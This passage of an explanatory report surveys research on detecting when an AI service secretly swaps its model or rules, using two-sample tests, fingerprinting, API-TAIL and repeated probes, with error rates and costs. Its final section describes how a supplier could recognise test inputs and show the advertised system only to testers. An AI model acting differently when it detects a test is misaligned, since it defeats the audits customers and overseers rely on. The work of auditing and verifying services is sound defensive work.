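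Response time is another clue. A computer can check a short note against 140 word rules almost instantly. In a test by Cai and colleagues, a fairly small language model running on its own processor took 65 milliseconds to produce its first token. But a slower reply could have other causes. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten companies that resell access to many developers' models, and warn that server load, routing and network conditions all affect response times. They also looked at the system fingerprint, a code that some services return with each answer and that typically changes when the model does. The hospital would see it only if the supplier passed it on.

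### Comparing two sets of answers

Most published experiments concern a different swap, in which a service advertises one language model and runs another. Both models give varying answers, so one mismatch proves little, and the tester has to compare two whole sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a method that later researchers have used as a standard of comparison. It is a *two-sample test*, and works like this:

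1. The tester sends 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, about ten times each. This gives 250 answers from each source.
2. For each prompt, the tester compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 30 of 50 positions on average, two from the service match in 32, and one from each match in 22. The difference score is 30 + 32 − 2 × 22 = 18. If the same model wrote both sets, the score should be close to zero.
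3. The tester mixes the two sets together, divides them at random into two new ones and recalculates the score, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of these random divisions give a score of 18 or more, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

In simulations, the test detected quantised models and models with a hidden statistical watermark at a median rate of 77.4 percent across several kinds of change. It detected every swap between two separate models, except that it caught about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

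Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, each one company's version of a Llama model. Eleven gave different answers from the model Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Quantisation or a wrongly applied setting can also change the answers, so the 11 endpoints were not necessarily running a different model. The researchers disclosed that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and said they had not shared the work with any of the tested companies before publication.

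### Error rates

Cai and colleagues found that the two-sample test usually misses a partial swap. When a fifth of a service's answers came from a quantised copy of the model, the test raised an alarm only about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag a service that had swapped nothing. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style distinguished quantised models from the originals no better than guessing would. The researchers also sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, always taking the highest-scoring token. The answers never matched exactly, so a tester can't use exact matching to compare a service with a separate copy of a language model, although it works very well for fixed rules.

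To measure errors properly, researchers need endpoints whose true model they know. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up three endpoints that ran the advertised model and three that ran a different one. They tried the two-sample test and *fingerprinting*, which compares a service's answers to set questions with a database of known models' answers.

| Test | Honest endpoint wrongly flagged | Swap missed |
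|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3% | 5% |
| Two-sample test | 4.67% | 18.67% |

Even a test with error rates as low as fingerprinting's can give mostly false alarms if swaps are rare. If one service in 100 had swapped its model, the test would flag about four, and only about one of those four would have made a swap. A customer should look for other evidence before accusing a supplier.

Zhang and colleagues then fingerprinted 24 endpoints run by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed. Fingerprinting matched all three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right model, but those versions answered only about 37 percent of questions from a medical exam correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish why. A customer who used the model for medical questions would have learned more from replaying a set of those questions.

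### Cheaper tests and partial swaps

Some newer tests need only very short answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Language models tend to favour certain options, and the favourites differ between models. The researchers asked five such questions 50 times each and compared the tallies with 1,000 earlier answers to each question from a trusted source.

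They tried this on 16 models and all 240 possible swaps between them. For the four models whose costs they studied, the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. But the test also flagged some changes that left the model in place. For example, when the researchers added an instruction to answer in lowercase, it flagged one DeepSeek model at least 99 percent of the time.

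Such an alarm would still be useful to a hospital that already knew its falls alert used a language model, because new instructions can change which patients the tool flags even if the model stays the same.

Honest services differ in their instructions and settings, which makes partial swaps particularly hard to detect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to distinguish these differences from a partial swap. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers is under that model. A hidden setting tends to shift the scores of all the answers together, while a partial swap adds a few very improbable answers. The test corrects for the common shift and counts the answers that are still very improbable.

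The test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. The next table gives its chance of detecting a swap with 200 requests when a service claims to run Qwen3.8-27B but secretly uses another model for 10 percent of its answers.

| Model used for 10% of answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
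| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows involve the same model, so the way a company runs a model can greatly affect the result. In the main short-answer trials, the two-sample test caught none of the 10 percent swaps. That comparison may be a little unfair to the older test, because Mei and colleagues adapted it and set its alarm threshold high enough to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

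### Comparing a service with its own past

All these model-to-model tests need a trusted copy or an official service for comparison. Chauvin and colleagues instead compare a service with its own earlier answers. They look for short prompts on which a model's first word varies even at temperature zero, because two words have almost equal scores. Even a small change to the parameters usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two words.

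The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of up to five such prompts on 53 endpoints, then sent each prompt three times a day for 23 days. If two words are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same word all three times that day in a quarter of cases, so they averaged the results across prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

The tests detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different, newer one. Most of the others had no such notice, so new models, new settings or changes in equipment could have caused them. Checking every hour would cost an average of about 52 cents a year per endpoint.

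### What applies to a swap from rules to a model

None of these experiments replaced fixed rules with a language model. The published detection rates depend on how much two language models differ, so they don't show how often a hospital would notice that a model had replaced its fixed rules. That would depend on how often the new model disagrees with the old rules.

The method of Chauvin and colleagues is the closest to what the hospital needs, because it compares a service with its own past and requires no trusted copy. It is also simpler to use with fixed rules, because a fixed rule has only one correct answer for each note. The hospital can save that answer and treat any other as evidence of a change, whereas recording a language model's normal range may take 50 answers.

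| Finding from swaps between models | Use when a model replaces fixed rules |
|---|---|
| An answer that the old system never gave suggests a change | Applies more strongly, because fixed rules don't vary |
| Partial swaps are harder to detect | Applies, but if 10% of notes expose the model, 29 notes give a 95% chance of detection |
| Hidden settings and instructions cause false alarms | Mostly doesn't apply, although rule updates and faults can cause mismatches |
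| Favourite options and writing style identify a model | Useful for a chatbot, but not for a tool that returns only "high" or "low" |
| A tester can calculate how improbable an answer is under the advertised model | Doesn't apply, because the supplier advertised rules |

The tester can also ask a chatbot something its scripts never covered. A fluent answer instead of a stock reply would be a strong sign of a new component, as it would have been with Tessa.

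If the supplier admits the swap and the hospital accepts the new model, the research on swaps between models applies directly, because the hospital then needs to know whether the host has replaced that model with another. It can look for borderline notes that the model sometimes labels "high" and sometimes "low", record how often each label appears, and resend those notes every week.

### Suppliers that recognise a test

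A dishonest supplier could try to recognise test inputs and use the advertised system for them and the substitute for everything else, a risk described by both Cai and colleagues and Miao and colleagues. Well-known benchmark questions are the easiest to recognise. Ordinary-looking notes sent at normal times through the hospital's usual connection are much harder to pick out, but no test based only on answers can rule out this evasion. Zhang and colleagues add that a service may change after it passes a test.

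Replay tests work best against a supplier that changed its software and didn't mention it, since that supplier has no reason to disguise the result. A customer who suspects deliberate concealment will probably need a contractual right to inspect the supplier's records.
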